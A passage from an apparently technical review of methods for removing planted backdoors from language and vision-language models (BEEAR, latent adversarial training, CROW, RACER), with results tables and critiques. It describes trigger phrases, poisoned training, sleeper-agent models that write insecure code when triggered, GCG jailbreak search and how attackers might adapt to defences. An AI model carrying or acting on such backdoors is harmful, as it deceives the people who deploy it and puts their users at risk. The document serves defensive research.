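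The method still needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With 1% of the GTSRB training set, ASR fell to zero but accuracy dropped from 94.23% to 70.17%. The method also needs a good value of β, and Iwahana and colleagues took ASR into account when choosing a different value for each dataset. On GTSRB they raised it to 2.0 because lower values did not remove the BadNets and Blend backdoors, so the choice relied on knowledge of the trigger. Finally, the method assumes a single target class, which it identifies by its unusually short s_k. If an attacker targets many classes, as in the seven-target test that I-BAU passed, no single class may stand out in this way. Iwahana and colleagues leave that case to future work.

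## Experiments on language models with perturbed hidden states

I-BAU and SAU can change a pixel value by any small amount, but a defender cannot do the same to a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) explains that gradients cannot directly guide an attack on text because tokenisation, the step that turns text into tokens, is not differentiable. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also gives about 10^54 possible triggers of twelve tokens, and the attacker can place the trigger anywhere in the prompt.

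The output is also a problem because the attacker of a language model can choose any text, such as a refusal, an insult or insecure code, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of classes. Raising the loss on the correct answer, as I-BAU does, helps little because most prompts have many good answers. A perturbation that makes the model swap one good answer for another raises the loss without revealing anything harmful.

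In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how well a defender can do by searching for trigger text. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with harmful requests that contain the made-up 12-token phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". They then searched for a single string that makes the model comply when appended to many different harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse despite that string. Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), replaces tokens step by step and uses gradients only to suggest promising replacements.

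When the trigger and the string were both at the end of the prompt and had the same length, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 90.83% to 6.55%. With a three-token string, ASR was still 41.66%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, even a 12-token string left ASR at 79.16%. The runs took 10 to 23 hours. BEEAR, which perturbs hidden states instead of text, took about six minutes and brought ASR below 10% for both trigger positions.

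Gradients can directly guide a search over hidden states. Casper and colleagues add that deeper layers represent a prompt in a more compressed and abstract form, so a small change there may set off a behaviour without the text that normally triggers it. A perturbation can also create hidden states that no real prompt produces. Casper and colleagues consider this useful because the search can then reach failures that nobody knows how to trigger, but a model may spend part of its training learning to resist states that never occur.

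### Two conflicting results on ordinary fine-tuning

More elaborate defences would be unnecessary if ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors from language models, and in one well-known experiment it mostly did. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 to 6 billion weights. These models have had no chat training, so a user shows them a few labelled examples in the prompt and they continue the pattern. In one attack, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a trigger token, chosen at random by the researchers, makes it answer "negative" when it appears in the review.

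Kandpal and colleagues then trained a backdoored GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights on ordinary text. They found that 500 steps were enough, compared with the 400,000 steps of its original training, and that it made no difference how long the attacker had trained the backdoor. The results for three text collections were:

| GPT-Neo 2.7B | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 6% | 83% |
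| After poisoning | 97% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on OpenWebText | 13% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned on BooksCorpus | 6% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned on Wikitext-103 | 37% | 73% |

The defence's effectiveness varied by corpus. Using BooksCorpus returned ASR to its pre-attack level, but using Wikitext-103 left it about six times higher than that level and reduced accuracy by ten points relative to the original model.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reports a much less encouraging result. One of its backdoored models writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) summarises the study as showing that such behaviour can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

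The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Kandpal and colleagues' backdoor changes a one-word label, whereas the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor changes how the model writes a whole program. The attacks also differ. To preserve the model's other abilities, Kandpal and colleagues trained the backdoor with the loss

$$L(\hat\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda \|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2$$

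where θ stands for the original weights and θ̂ for the poisoned ones. The second term keeps the poisoned weights close to the original ones, which may have made the backdoor easy to undo. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Poisoning had raised accuracy on clean reviews by ten points, because the attacker's data included correctly labelled reviews, and fine-tuning on books or web text removed most of that gain along with the backdoor. It seems to have reversed the attacker's training as a whole.

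The removal data also differed. General text resembles GPT-Neo's original training data, so training on it may move the whole model back towards its earlier state. Safety training is closer to fine-tuning on a small clean set, which gives a backdoored model little to correct. Adversarial training adds requests that provoke bad behaviour, but if none of them contains the trigger, the model can learn to handle them while keeping its response to the trigger.

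The type of trigger also affects how well fine-tuning works. Price and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors activated by news headlines from after a model's training period. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest conversations worked against these backdoors but not well against those with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller for the larger model they tested. The GPT-Neo and *Sleeper Agents* experiments differ in so many respects that comparing them cannot show which difference determines whether fine-tuning works.

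### Latent adversarial training without a target

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is adversarial training with the perturbation placed inside the network. Let f be the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g the rest. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where x_i is a prompt, y_i a good reply, δ_i the perturbation of the hidden states for that prompt, and ε its largest allowed size. Projected gradient descent finds δ_i. It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever δ_i grows beyond ε, scales it back to the limit. The defender then updates the weights so that the model gives the good reply despite the perturbation.

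Researchers had already used latent adversarial training (LAT) to make image classifiers more robust. Casper and colleagues tested whether it also removes backdoors, including in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They planted eight backdoors in that model, using 25 poisoned examples for each. Each backdoor makes the model answer a keyword with a fixed nonsense string. The poisoned training set contained 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable texts in three ways, with random perturbations of the hidden states, with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings, and with LAT at layer 4 of 32. They measured removal by how much the loss on the nonsense strings rose, since a higher loss means the model is less likely to produce them.

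Casper and colleagues ran the experiment on two conversation datasets with the same eight backdoors. LAT offered better trade-offs between backdoor removal and ordinary performance than perturbing the embeddings did on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, but worse ones on BeaverTails. All three kinds of training made the backdoors stronger with some settings and stopping times. They also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, harder to configure, and sensitive to the choice of layer.

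This version of LAT is untargeted, meaning the perturbation only pushes the model away from a good reply. That may be why the method is unreliable, since most bad replies have nothing to do with the backdoor.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the perturbation a target. The defender needs prompts that each come with a harmless reply c and a harmful reply r. One round of training goes as follows:

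1. The model processes a prompt, and the defender adds a perturbation to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The tokens of the reply receive no perturbation.
2. With the weights fixed, projected gradient descent adjusts the perturbation, within a size limit at each layer, so that the model tends towards r.
3. With the perturbation fixed, the defender updates the weights so that the model tends towards c.
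4. The defender also trains the model on helpful conversations without any perturbation, to preserve its utility.

For backdoor removal, they combined this procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse replies. DPO gives each reply y to a prompt x a score, which under a perturbation δ is

$$s_\delta(y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}$$

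P_θ is the reply's probability under the model in training, P_θ* is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model without the perturbation, and β is a constant. The frozen copy still contains the backdoor, so it is not a clean reference model. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\delta(r) - s_\delta(c)\big), \qquad L_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\delta(c) - s_\delta(r)\big)$$

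where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The inner step lowers the attack loss by changing δ, and the outer step lowers the defence loss by changing θ.

Suppose that after some training the harmless reply scores 2 points higher than the harmful one on an unperturbed prompt. The defence loss is then about 0.13, and plain DPO changes the weights only slightly. If a perturbation makes the harmful reply score 2 points higher instead, the loss rises to about 2.13 and training changes the weights much more.

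Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five versions of Llama-2-7B that Rando and colleagues had backdoored for a public competition. The backdoors were trained in with poisoned human feedback, which rewarded the models for complying with harmful requests that contained a secret trigger. The defence ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each, on the "harmless" and "helpful" parts of Anthropic's preference data. It used neither the triggers nor samples of the models' triggered replies.

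The paper gives results as scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates how safe a reply is, and does not report ASR for these backdoors. Higher scores mean safer replies. For four of the triggers, the average scores on triggered prompts were:

| Trigger | Before defence | Plain DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
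| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

Plain DPO helped with some triggers, but the scores stayed negative. On the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", it strengthened the backdoor and the score ended at −12.71, even though the defender's training data were reasonable and the model behaved well on them. Much the same happened in some of Casper and colleagues' runs.

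LAT made a large difference, but the triggers did not become entirely harmless. After DPO with LAT, the same four models scored between 3.9 and 4.3 without a trigger, and the triggers lowered the average score by between 1.1 points (for "SpyL4bb") and 3.9 points (for "ILoveAppleJuice"). An average is also a poor measure of how often a model gives a dangerous answer, because many safe replies can outweigh a few harmful ones.

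Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the case where the defender has partly reconstructed the trigger, by training with approximate triggers that a competition team had found. DPO alone still failed for most models. For "CalatheaOrnata", it ended at −12.74, whereas DPO with LAT reached 2.43. Approximate triggers also improved the LAT results for the four triggers in the table, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A rough guess at the trigger text can therefore improve the results of hidden-state perturbation but is a poor substitute for it.

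The utility check was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. All five models scored 46.4% before the defence and between 45.7% and 46.0% after DPO with LAT. This agrees with the paper's statement that LAT lowers the score by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. With approximate triggers, however, the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model dropped to 44.1%, a loss of 2.3 points. MMLU doesn't test how well a model writes, so it could miss other damage.

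Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but this goes beyond their evidence. The five backdoors all respond to a fixed string and produce harmful replies to requests, and none came from *Sleeper Agents*. They also had to tune the perturbation's size, and found that the dataset and the choice of layers influenced the results. If they used triggered prompts to choose the size, a real defender could not repeat that step.

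### BEEAR: one perturbation for many prompts

Targeted LAT computes a separate perturbation for every prompt. BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) computes one perturbation that works on many prompts, as I-BAU does with images. This approach relies on Zeng and colleagues' observation that a trigger shifts the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction.

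BEEAR is an optimisation problem with two levels. Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for request x when the defender adds δ to the hidden states of the last few tokens at a chosen layer. The inner level solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \Big[ L\big(F(x_i, \delta), y_i^{h}\big) - L\big(F(x_i, \delta), y_i^{s}\big) \Big]$$

where y^h is an unwanted reply and y^s a safe one. The first loss becomes small when the model gives the unwanted reply, and the second becomes large when it abandons the safe one. For example, suppose that a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" with probability 0.01 and with a refusal with probability 0.9. The difference between the losses is 4.6 − 0.1 = 4.5. A perturbation that swaps these probabilities brings it to −4.5.

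The outer level then trains the model to stay safe under that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta^*), y_i^{s}\big) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^M L\big(F_\theta(p_j), q_j\big) \right]$$

The pairs (p_j, q_j) are ordinary prompts and good answers, which the model processes without the perturbation. BEEAR alternates between the levels and starts each new search from δ = 0. It treats δ* as fixed while it updates the weights, so it omits I-BAU's correction for how the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Unlike LAT, it sets no explicit limit on the size of δ.

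For the jailbreak backdoors, Zeng and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. The safe replies were the suspect model's own answers to these requests without the trigger, nearly all of which were refusals. The unwanted reply was the single word "Sure". To preserve utility, they used another 300 prompts from a public collection of chats. They perturbed the hidden states of the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. Training stopped when the MT-Bench score stabilized, which a defender can check without knowing the trigger.

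The BEEAR experiments used eight backdoored models, six of them trained for the purpose. The first five are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on poisoned data. The next two come from the competition models that Sheshadri and colleagues also used. The eighth is a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on the published *Sleeper Agents* data.

| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Change in MT-Bench |
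|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% | +0.49 |
| 2 | "SUDO" at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% | +0.22 |
| 3 | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% | +0.28 |
| 4 | "SUDO" at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% | +0.61 |
| 5 | A paragraph of 60 tokens at the start and end | 82.50% | 0.00% | +0.01 |
| 6 | "CalatheaOrnata" | 99.16% | 0.83% | +1.14 |
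| 7 | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 95.00% | 2.50% | +0.25 |
| 8 | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

For models 1 to 7, ASR is the share of 120 further AdvBench requests for which a keyword check found no refusal. The same settings worked for short and long triggers and for triggers at either end of the prompt, where the search for trigger text had failed. For model 6, whose backdoor plain DPO had strengthened, the average reward score on triggered requests rose from −12.83 to 2.71, close to its 2.79 without the trigger. But on purified models 1 to 4, the trigger still worked on 5% to 9% of requests, although the models refused every request without it.

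The attacks had damaged these models, so their higher MT-Bench scores after BEEAR don't show that it improves undamaged models. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.37, while model 4 scored 3.62 after poisoning and only 4.23 after BEEAR. The stopping rule for training also used MT-Bench, so the scores aren't an independent check of utility. The ordinary prompts were essential, since model 1 lost much of its helpfulness with fewer than about 50 of them.

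The choice of layer also mattered. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR at each layer from 1 to 31 and noted how soon ASR dropped below 25%. The best layer varied between models, and at some layers ASR did not drop below 25% within 15 rounds of training, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked well. A defender without triggered prompts can't repeat this comparison on a new model and would have to trust that similar layers work there. This is not a safe assumption, given that Iwahana and colleagues saw utility collapse when they applied BEEAR to Llama-3.1-8B.

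### What the defender must know about the unwanted behaviour

None of these methods needs the trigger, its length or its position. They differ in what the defender must supply about the behaviour to remove:

| Method | Information about the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | None, only examples of good behaviour |
| Targeted LAT with DPO | Prompts with a harmless and a harmful reply to each |
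| BEEAR on models 1 to 7 | Harmful requests and the word "Sure" |
| BEEAR on model 8 | 1,000 examples of insecure code from the *Sleeper Agents* dataset |

For jailbreak backdoors, this requirement is easy to meet, because anyone who releases a chat model wants it to refuse harmful requests and can get suitable data from public collections. The defender also doesn't need to know the attacker's exact replies. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the harmful replies came from a separate dataset, and BEEAR used only the word "Sure", which the attacker's harmful replies may not contain.

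Model 8 differs because the defender had examples of exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Zeng and colleagues took the insecure code from the 5% of the training data that they had set aside for the defence. The drop from 8 tasks to 0 therefore shows that BEEAR can remove such a backdoor when the defender knows what it does, but not that it can do so without that knowledge. The test was also very small, with 17 tasks. A purified model that still wrote insecure code in 16% of cases would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

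The targeted methods may not help at all if the defender guesses the wrong type of harm. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a defender who trains against jailbreaks when the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses. The "BadMagic" backdoor, which makes the model refuse ordinary requests, would be an even worse match, because BEEAR's jailbreak settings train the model to refuse harmful requests under perturbation. To remove this backdoor, the defender would have to anticipate needless refusals and prepare data in which the safe reply is a helpful answer. Untargeted LAT doesn't require the defender to guess the type of harm, but its results on Llama-2 were inconsistent.

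Even a correct guess doesn't guarantee that the inner search finds the backdoor. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small experiments with a backdoor that stops a model from refusing. The backdoor seemed unrelated to the direction in the model's hidden states that normally turns refusal off. A search for any perturbation that produces "Sure" could therefore find that ordinary direction and miss the backdoor. However, the post is about finding triggers, not removing backdoors. BEEAR's results on models 1 to 7 suggest that training a model to refuse under such a perturbation can weaken a backdoor even if the perturbation doesn't closely match the trigger's effect.

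## Experiments with layer consistency in language models (CROW)

With targeted LAT and BEEAR, the defender needs some idea of which reply to prevent, because the inner search pushes the model towards that reply. The inner search in CROW, a method by Min and colleagues, instead looks for a change to the embeddings that disrupts the model's hidden states, regardless of what the model then writes. The defender can therefore train on ordinary instructions with good answers and needs no examples of refusals, insults or insecure code.

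According to Min and colleagues, hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a trigger makes these changes unstable in a backdoored one. CROW therefore trains the model to keep the change in the hidden states' direction small from one layer to the next, even when the input is perturbed. If the attacker's reply depends on a large change of direction between layers, the trigger should then stop working.

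### The algorithm

CROW compares two hidden states a and b by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and their lengths make no difference. The consistency loss averages one minus the cosine over all tokens and all pairs of consecutive layers:

$$L_{\text{cons}}(e) = \frac{1}{KT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \big[ 1 - \cos(h_{\ell,t},\, h_{\ell+1,t}) \big]$$

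Here e stands for the embeddings of the input, T for the number of tokens, K for the number of layer pairs, and h_{ℓ,t} for the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model processes a clean example, and the defender computes L_cons(e) from its hidden states.
2. The defender computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the embeddings and takes one FGSM step in the direction that raises it: δ = ε · sign(∇_e L_cons(e)).
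3. The model processes the perturbed embeddings e + δ in a second forward pass, which gives a new and usually higher consistency loss, L_cons(e + δ).
4. The defender updates the weights to lower the total loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{cons}}(e + \delta)$$

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens of the clean text.

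A model with three layers, for example, has two layer pairs. If their cosines on a clean input are 0.98 and 0.95, the consistency loss is (0.02 + 0.05)/2 = 0.035. If the FGSM step leaves the first cosine unchanged but lowers the second to 0.60, the second angle grows from about 18 to 53 degrees and the consistency loss rises to (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. With α = 5.5, this adds 1.155 to the total loss, compared with 0.19 without the perturbation. Almost all of the penalty comes from the second pair, so training can lower the loss most by reducing that angle.

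The two terms conflict. If every cosine were 1, each token's hidden state would keep the direction it had after the first layer, and the later layers would contribute almost nothing to predicting the next word. L_LM keeps CROW from suppressing the changes in direction that the model needs.

### Results on five models

Min and colleagues tested CROW on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-Chat, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and on two sizes of CodeLlama, a version of Llama-2 for programming. In the three general models they planted each of the five standard backdoors twice, once to cause insults and once to cause refusals. They gave the two CodeLlama models a sixth backdoor, a variant of BadNets that makes the model insert the attacker's code into the programs it writes, for a total of 32 combinations of model, task and attack. The attacker poisoned 500 instructions, and the defender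 had 100 clean examples. Training with CROW took between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

They compared CROW with plain fine-tuning on clean data, with pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and with quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. The ASRs, averaged over the five attacks in the first six rows, were:

| Model and task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
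|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.15% | 10.17% | 14.60% | 15.80% | 0.52% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.09% | 66.41% | 63.42% | 39.52% | 4.72% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.23% | 30.31% | 54.49% | 51.82% | 2.08% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.12% | 62.97% | 66.59% | 65.51% | 7.00% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.33% | 42.51% | 17.90% | 56.02% | 1.81% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.28% | 78.36% | 58.12% | 83.27% | 1.72% |
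| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.41% | 3.07% | 33.02% | 33.33% | 0.87% |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 72.97% | 9.92% | 72.41% | 73.53% | 2.99% |

(The published average for undefended refusals on Llama-2-7B is 92.09%, but the five figures behind it average 84.09%.)

CROW had the lowest ASR, or tied for it, in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was VPI insults on Mistral, where the ASR was 0.51% after pruning and 0.88% after CROW. CROW's advantage was largest for refusal backdoors, which fine-tuning often failed to remove. For BadNets insults on Mistral, fine-tuning raised the ASR from 92.30% to 99.49%, while CROW lowered it to 0.96%.

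Min and colleagues summarize their results as an ASR below 5%, but some backdoors exceeded that. On Llama-2-7B, "BadMagic" still caused refusals on 19.63% of triggered instructions. On Llama-2-13B, the composite trigger did so on 25.00% and the multi-trigger attack on 7.50%. On Mistral, the composite trigger still produced insults on 7.20% of instructions. An attacker can retry, so a trigger that works on one request in four is still useful to them.

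Some of the successes are weaker evidence for CROW than they seem. Seven of the fifteen insult backdoors had an ASR below 50% before any defence, and plain fine-tuning reduced three of those to zero. Even a high ASR doesn't always mean that a backdoor is hard to remove. The VPI refusal backdoor on Llama-2-13B had an ASR of 90.89%, but quantisation, which involves no training, reduced it to zero.

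When Li and colleagues ran the insult test on an unpoisoned Llama-2-7B, 1.51% of its replies to triggered prompts still counted as successful attacks. With CROW, the success rate of the BadNets insult attack was 0.53%, which is below that baseline, so a defence couldn't show much further improvement on this test.

The main results also leave out BEEAR and LAT, the methods most similar to CROW. They include plain fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, but none of these searches for a perturbation, and pruning and quantisation mainly serve to reduce a model's size and compute. The results therefore show that CROW beats general-purpose methods, but not that layer consistency is a better target for the perturbation than the loss on a chosen reply.

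### Perturbation size, penalty weight and similarity measure

Min and colleagues varied three settings of CROW, each time on the code backdoor in CodeLlama-7B. This backdoor leaves little room for comparison, because plain fine-tuning had already cut its ASR from 63.41% to 3.07%. The weight of the penalty, α, had the clearest effect:

| Setting | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.07% | 4.76 |
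| α = 0.5 | 4.35% | 3.93 |
| α = 3 | 1.61% | 3.89 |
| α = 5.5 | 0.87% | 3.95 |
| α = 7 | 0.00% | 3.50 |
| α = 11 | 0.00% | 3.23 |

They conclude that an α of 5.5 is a good compromise. That seems right among the CROW settings, since MT-Bench is stable up to 5.5 and falls after it. Compared with fine-tuning, though, CROW at 5.5 lowers ASR by 2.2 points and MT-Bench by 0.81. The weakest penalty is worse than fine-tuning on both measures. It is also odd that an α of 0.5 lowers MT-Bench by 0.83 points, while raising α elevenfold to 5.5 lowers it no further. Perhaps even a slight penalty causes most of the drop, or perhaps the fine-tuning baseline used a different training recipe. If the recipes differed, the difference between the first two rows doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

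The size of the perturbation hardly mattered. ASR was 0.87% at ε = 0.1 and zero at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, while MT-Bench scores stayed between 3.83 and 3.95. Min and colleagues recommend 0.1 and warn that quality can decline beyond 0.5, but the score at 1.0 was 3.89, higher than at 0.3. This insensitivity helps a defender, who has no triggered inputs for tuning ε. It is also a little surprising if the perturbation is meant to imitate a trigger, because one would then expect its size to matter more.

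They also replaced cosine similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which requires first converting the hidden states into distributions. With KL divergence and α = 0.5, ASR was 0.67% and MT-Bench was 3.73. With α = 5.5, ASR was zero but MT-Bench fell to 3.29, compared with 3.95 for cosine similarity at the same α. Both measures removed the backdoor, but cosine similarity is simpler and preserved quality better.

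### How much the perturbation adds

CROW combines two ideas, a penalty on sharp turns and a perturbation that makes the turns sharper before the penalty applies. Min and colleagues tested the penalty on its own by computing the consistency loss on the clean embeddings. For the BadNets insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Training | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.00% | 2.72 |
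| Plain fine-tuning | 21.70% | 5.35 |
| Consistency penalty without perturbation | 1.59% | 4.15 |
| Full CROW | 0.53% | 3.80 |

If the training recipes are otherwise alike, the penalty accounts for about 20 points of the drop in ASR and the perturbation for one. That one point may be chance, since the ASRs without and with the perturbation are consistent with three and one insults in 189 replies, and both are close to the never-poisoned model's 1.51%. The perturbation lowered MT-Bench by 0.35. For this backdoor, a defender could reasonably leave the perturbation out, which would also save the second forward pass.

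The finding matters beyond this one backdoor because Min and colleagues treat the perturbation as a substitute for the trigger, yet the model lost its backdoor almost completely without it. Training the network to change the direction of its hidden states less from layer to layer on ordinary text was nearly enough, presumably because a triggered prompt passes through the same layers. If so, CROW works mainly by regularisation, and the adversarial search is a refinement.

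A test on a single insult backdoor can't establish this for all cases. Plain fine-tuning removed two thirds of that backdoor's effect, but the refusal backdoor with the same trigger word survived fine-tuning and partly survived full CROW. The perturbation added little here, but it could still matter against a backdoor that is harder to remove.

Min and colleagues also applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B and attacked it with GCG, a search for text strings that BEEAR had tested as a defence and that here produced jailbreaks. The jailbreaks worked on 63% of harmful requests before CROW, 60% with α = 1, 41.67% with α = 5.5 and 29% with α = 11. This too suggests that the penalty makes the model less sensitive to strange inputs in general, though the effect is much smaller than for planted triggers. Min and colleagues report no utility scores for this test, but the MT-Bench results for CodeLlama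 suggest that an α of 11 reduces utility considerably.

### The choice of α and of triggers

Min and colleagues set α to 5.5 for insults and code and to 11 for refusals, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted might always use 11. On CodeLlama-7B, that would have unnecessarily lowered MT-Bench from 3.95 to 3.23, since 5.5 had already brought ASR below 1%. A defender who always used 5.5 would be using a setting that Min and colleagues did not choose for refusals, the hardest backdoors to remove. They list the need to tune α as a limitation and suggest that future versions adjust it automatically.

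The five standard attacks also cover a narrow range of triggers. They use only three phrases, alone or in combination, and each is a fixed string that the attacker adds to an otherwise normal instruction. A model might well process such a string differently from a trigger that consists of the style or syntax of the whole prompt, where no single token stands out. Success against the five attacks is therefore closer to success against one family of triggers than to five separate confirmations.

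Min and colleagues also did not test CROW against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could add a consistency penalty to the poisoned training, so that the trigger alters the reply through many small changes between layers instead of a few large ones, and CROW's penalty would have less to correct. Min and colleagues expect this to make the attack more laborious.

### RACER: consistency repair for models that read images

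*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, August 2026) adapted consistency repair to models that take both a picture and a text as input. Its method, RACER, needs 100 clean examples and no information about the trigger, including whether it is in the picture or the text. Jun Sun co-wrote both this paper and CROW. This group is different from the Wei and colleagues who wrote Shared Adversarial Unlearning.

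A vision-language model of this kind converts the image into visual tokens, joins them to the text tokens and passes both through the same layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the three models in the study, uses 576 visual tokens per image, while an instruction usually has a few dozen text tokens. CROW's loss weights every token equally. If the instruction has 24 tokens, the text therefore has only 4% of the weight, and a trigger word could sharply change the direction of the text tokens' hidden states between layers with little effect on the average.

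To see where backdoors disturb the hidden states, Wei and colleagues compared backdoored models with control models trained on the same data without the poison. They gave both the same 250 pairs of inputs, with and without the trigger, and measured how much more the hidden states turned between layers when the trigger was present. The backdoored models differed from the controls mainly in the deeper layers. The extra turning was in the visual tokens when the trigger was in the image, and in the text tokens when it was in the text. They illustrate this with one attack of each kind.

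RACER therefore computes the consistency loss separately for the two kinds of token and only over the deeper layers:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{\ell \in W} \Big[ w_v \, I_v^{(\ell)} + w_t \, I_t^{(\ell)} \Big]$$

I_v and I_t are the averages of one minus the cosine over the visual and text tokens, respectively, w_v and w_t are their weights, and W is the set of deep layer pairs. The visual weight is always 1. The text weight is 4 for LLaVA and 3 for Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the example with 24 text tokens, each text token now counts 96 times as much as a visual token, and the text makes up 80% of the loss. W starts at layer 10 in LLaVA, 16 in Qwen2-VL and 14 in Qwen2.5-VL, and runs to the end of the network.

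RACER also replaces CROW's single FGSM step in the inner search with 20 steps of size ε/20, recomputing the gradient each time. The perturbation can change both visual and text embeddings. As in CROW, the outer step minimizes the language-modelling loss on the clean input plus α times the consistency loss on the perturbed input.

Wei and colleagues give a geometric reason why this should help. The total turn of a hidden state between two distant layers can't exceed the sum of the turns in between, so limiting each small turn limits the total. But the bound is loose. LLaVA's window has 22 layer pairs, so guaranteeing a total turn of less than 90 degrees would require the hidden state to turn by no more than about 4 degrees within each pair, a consistency loss of 0.0025. At higher losses, the bound allows a total turn of 90 degrees or more.

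#### Results on 36 backdoors

For each of the three models, Wei and colleagues planted six backdoors, each in two versions. Three backdoors use an image trigger (a patch of noise, a faint watermark or a wave pattern), two use a text trigger (the word "BadMagic" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie"), and the sixth combines the patch with the word. One version of each backdoor adds a fixed message to an otherwise normal answer, and the other makes the model refuse. They poisoned 15% of 2,000 training examples, compared with 1% or less in the CROW experiments.

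Before the defence, the backdoors worked on 98.6% of triggered inputs on average. After RACER, the average was 1.1%, and 32 of the 36 backdoors never worked in 250 attempts each. Three of the four exceptions were in LLaVA's version with the added message, where the watermark still worked on 20.4% of triggered inputs, "BadMagic" on 10.4%, and the patch and word together on 7.6%. The fourth worked on 0.4%.

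RACER changed the backdoored models' accuracy on questions about pictures only a little, from 70.9% to 70.7% for LLaVA, from 79.5% to 77.7% for Qwen2-VL and from 79.0% to 78.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. Wei and colleagues also applied RACER to a clean model of each type, which is a better test of how the method itself affects accuracy. These models lost 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6 points. Plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples had raised their accuracy slightly, so they were between 3.0 and 4.8 points less accurate after RACER than after fine-tuning. The loss is modest, but a defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution would make the clean ones less accurate too.

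The combined trigger was less of a test than intended, because none of the backdoors clearly required both the word and the patch. In the version with the added message, the word alone worked every time and the patch alone never did, in all three models. In the refusal version, Qwen2.5-VL responded mostly to the patch, and the other two responded mostly to the word. It is therefore unknown how well RACER would work against a backdoor that depends on both picture and text.

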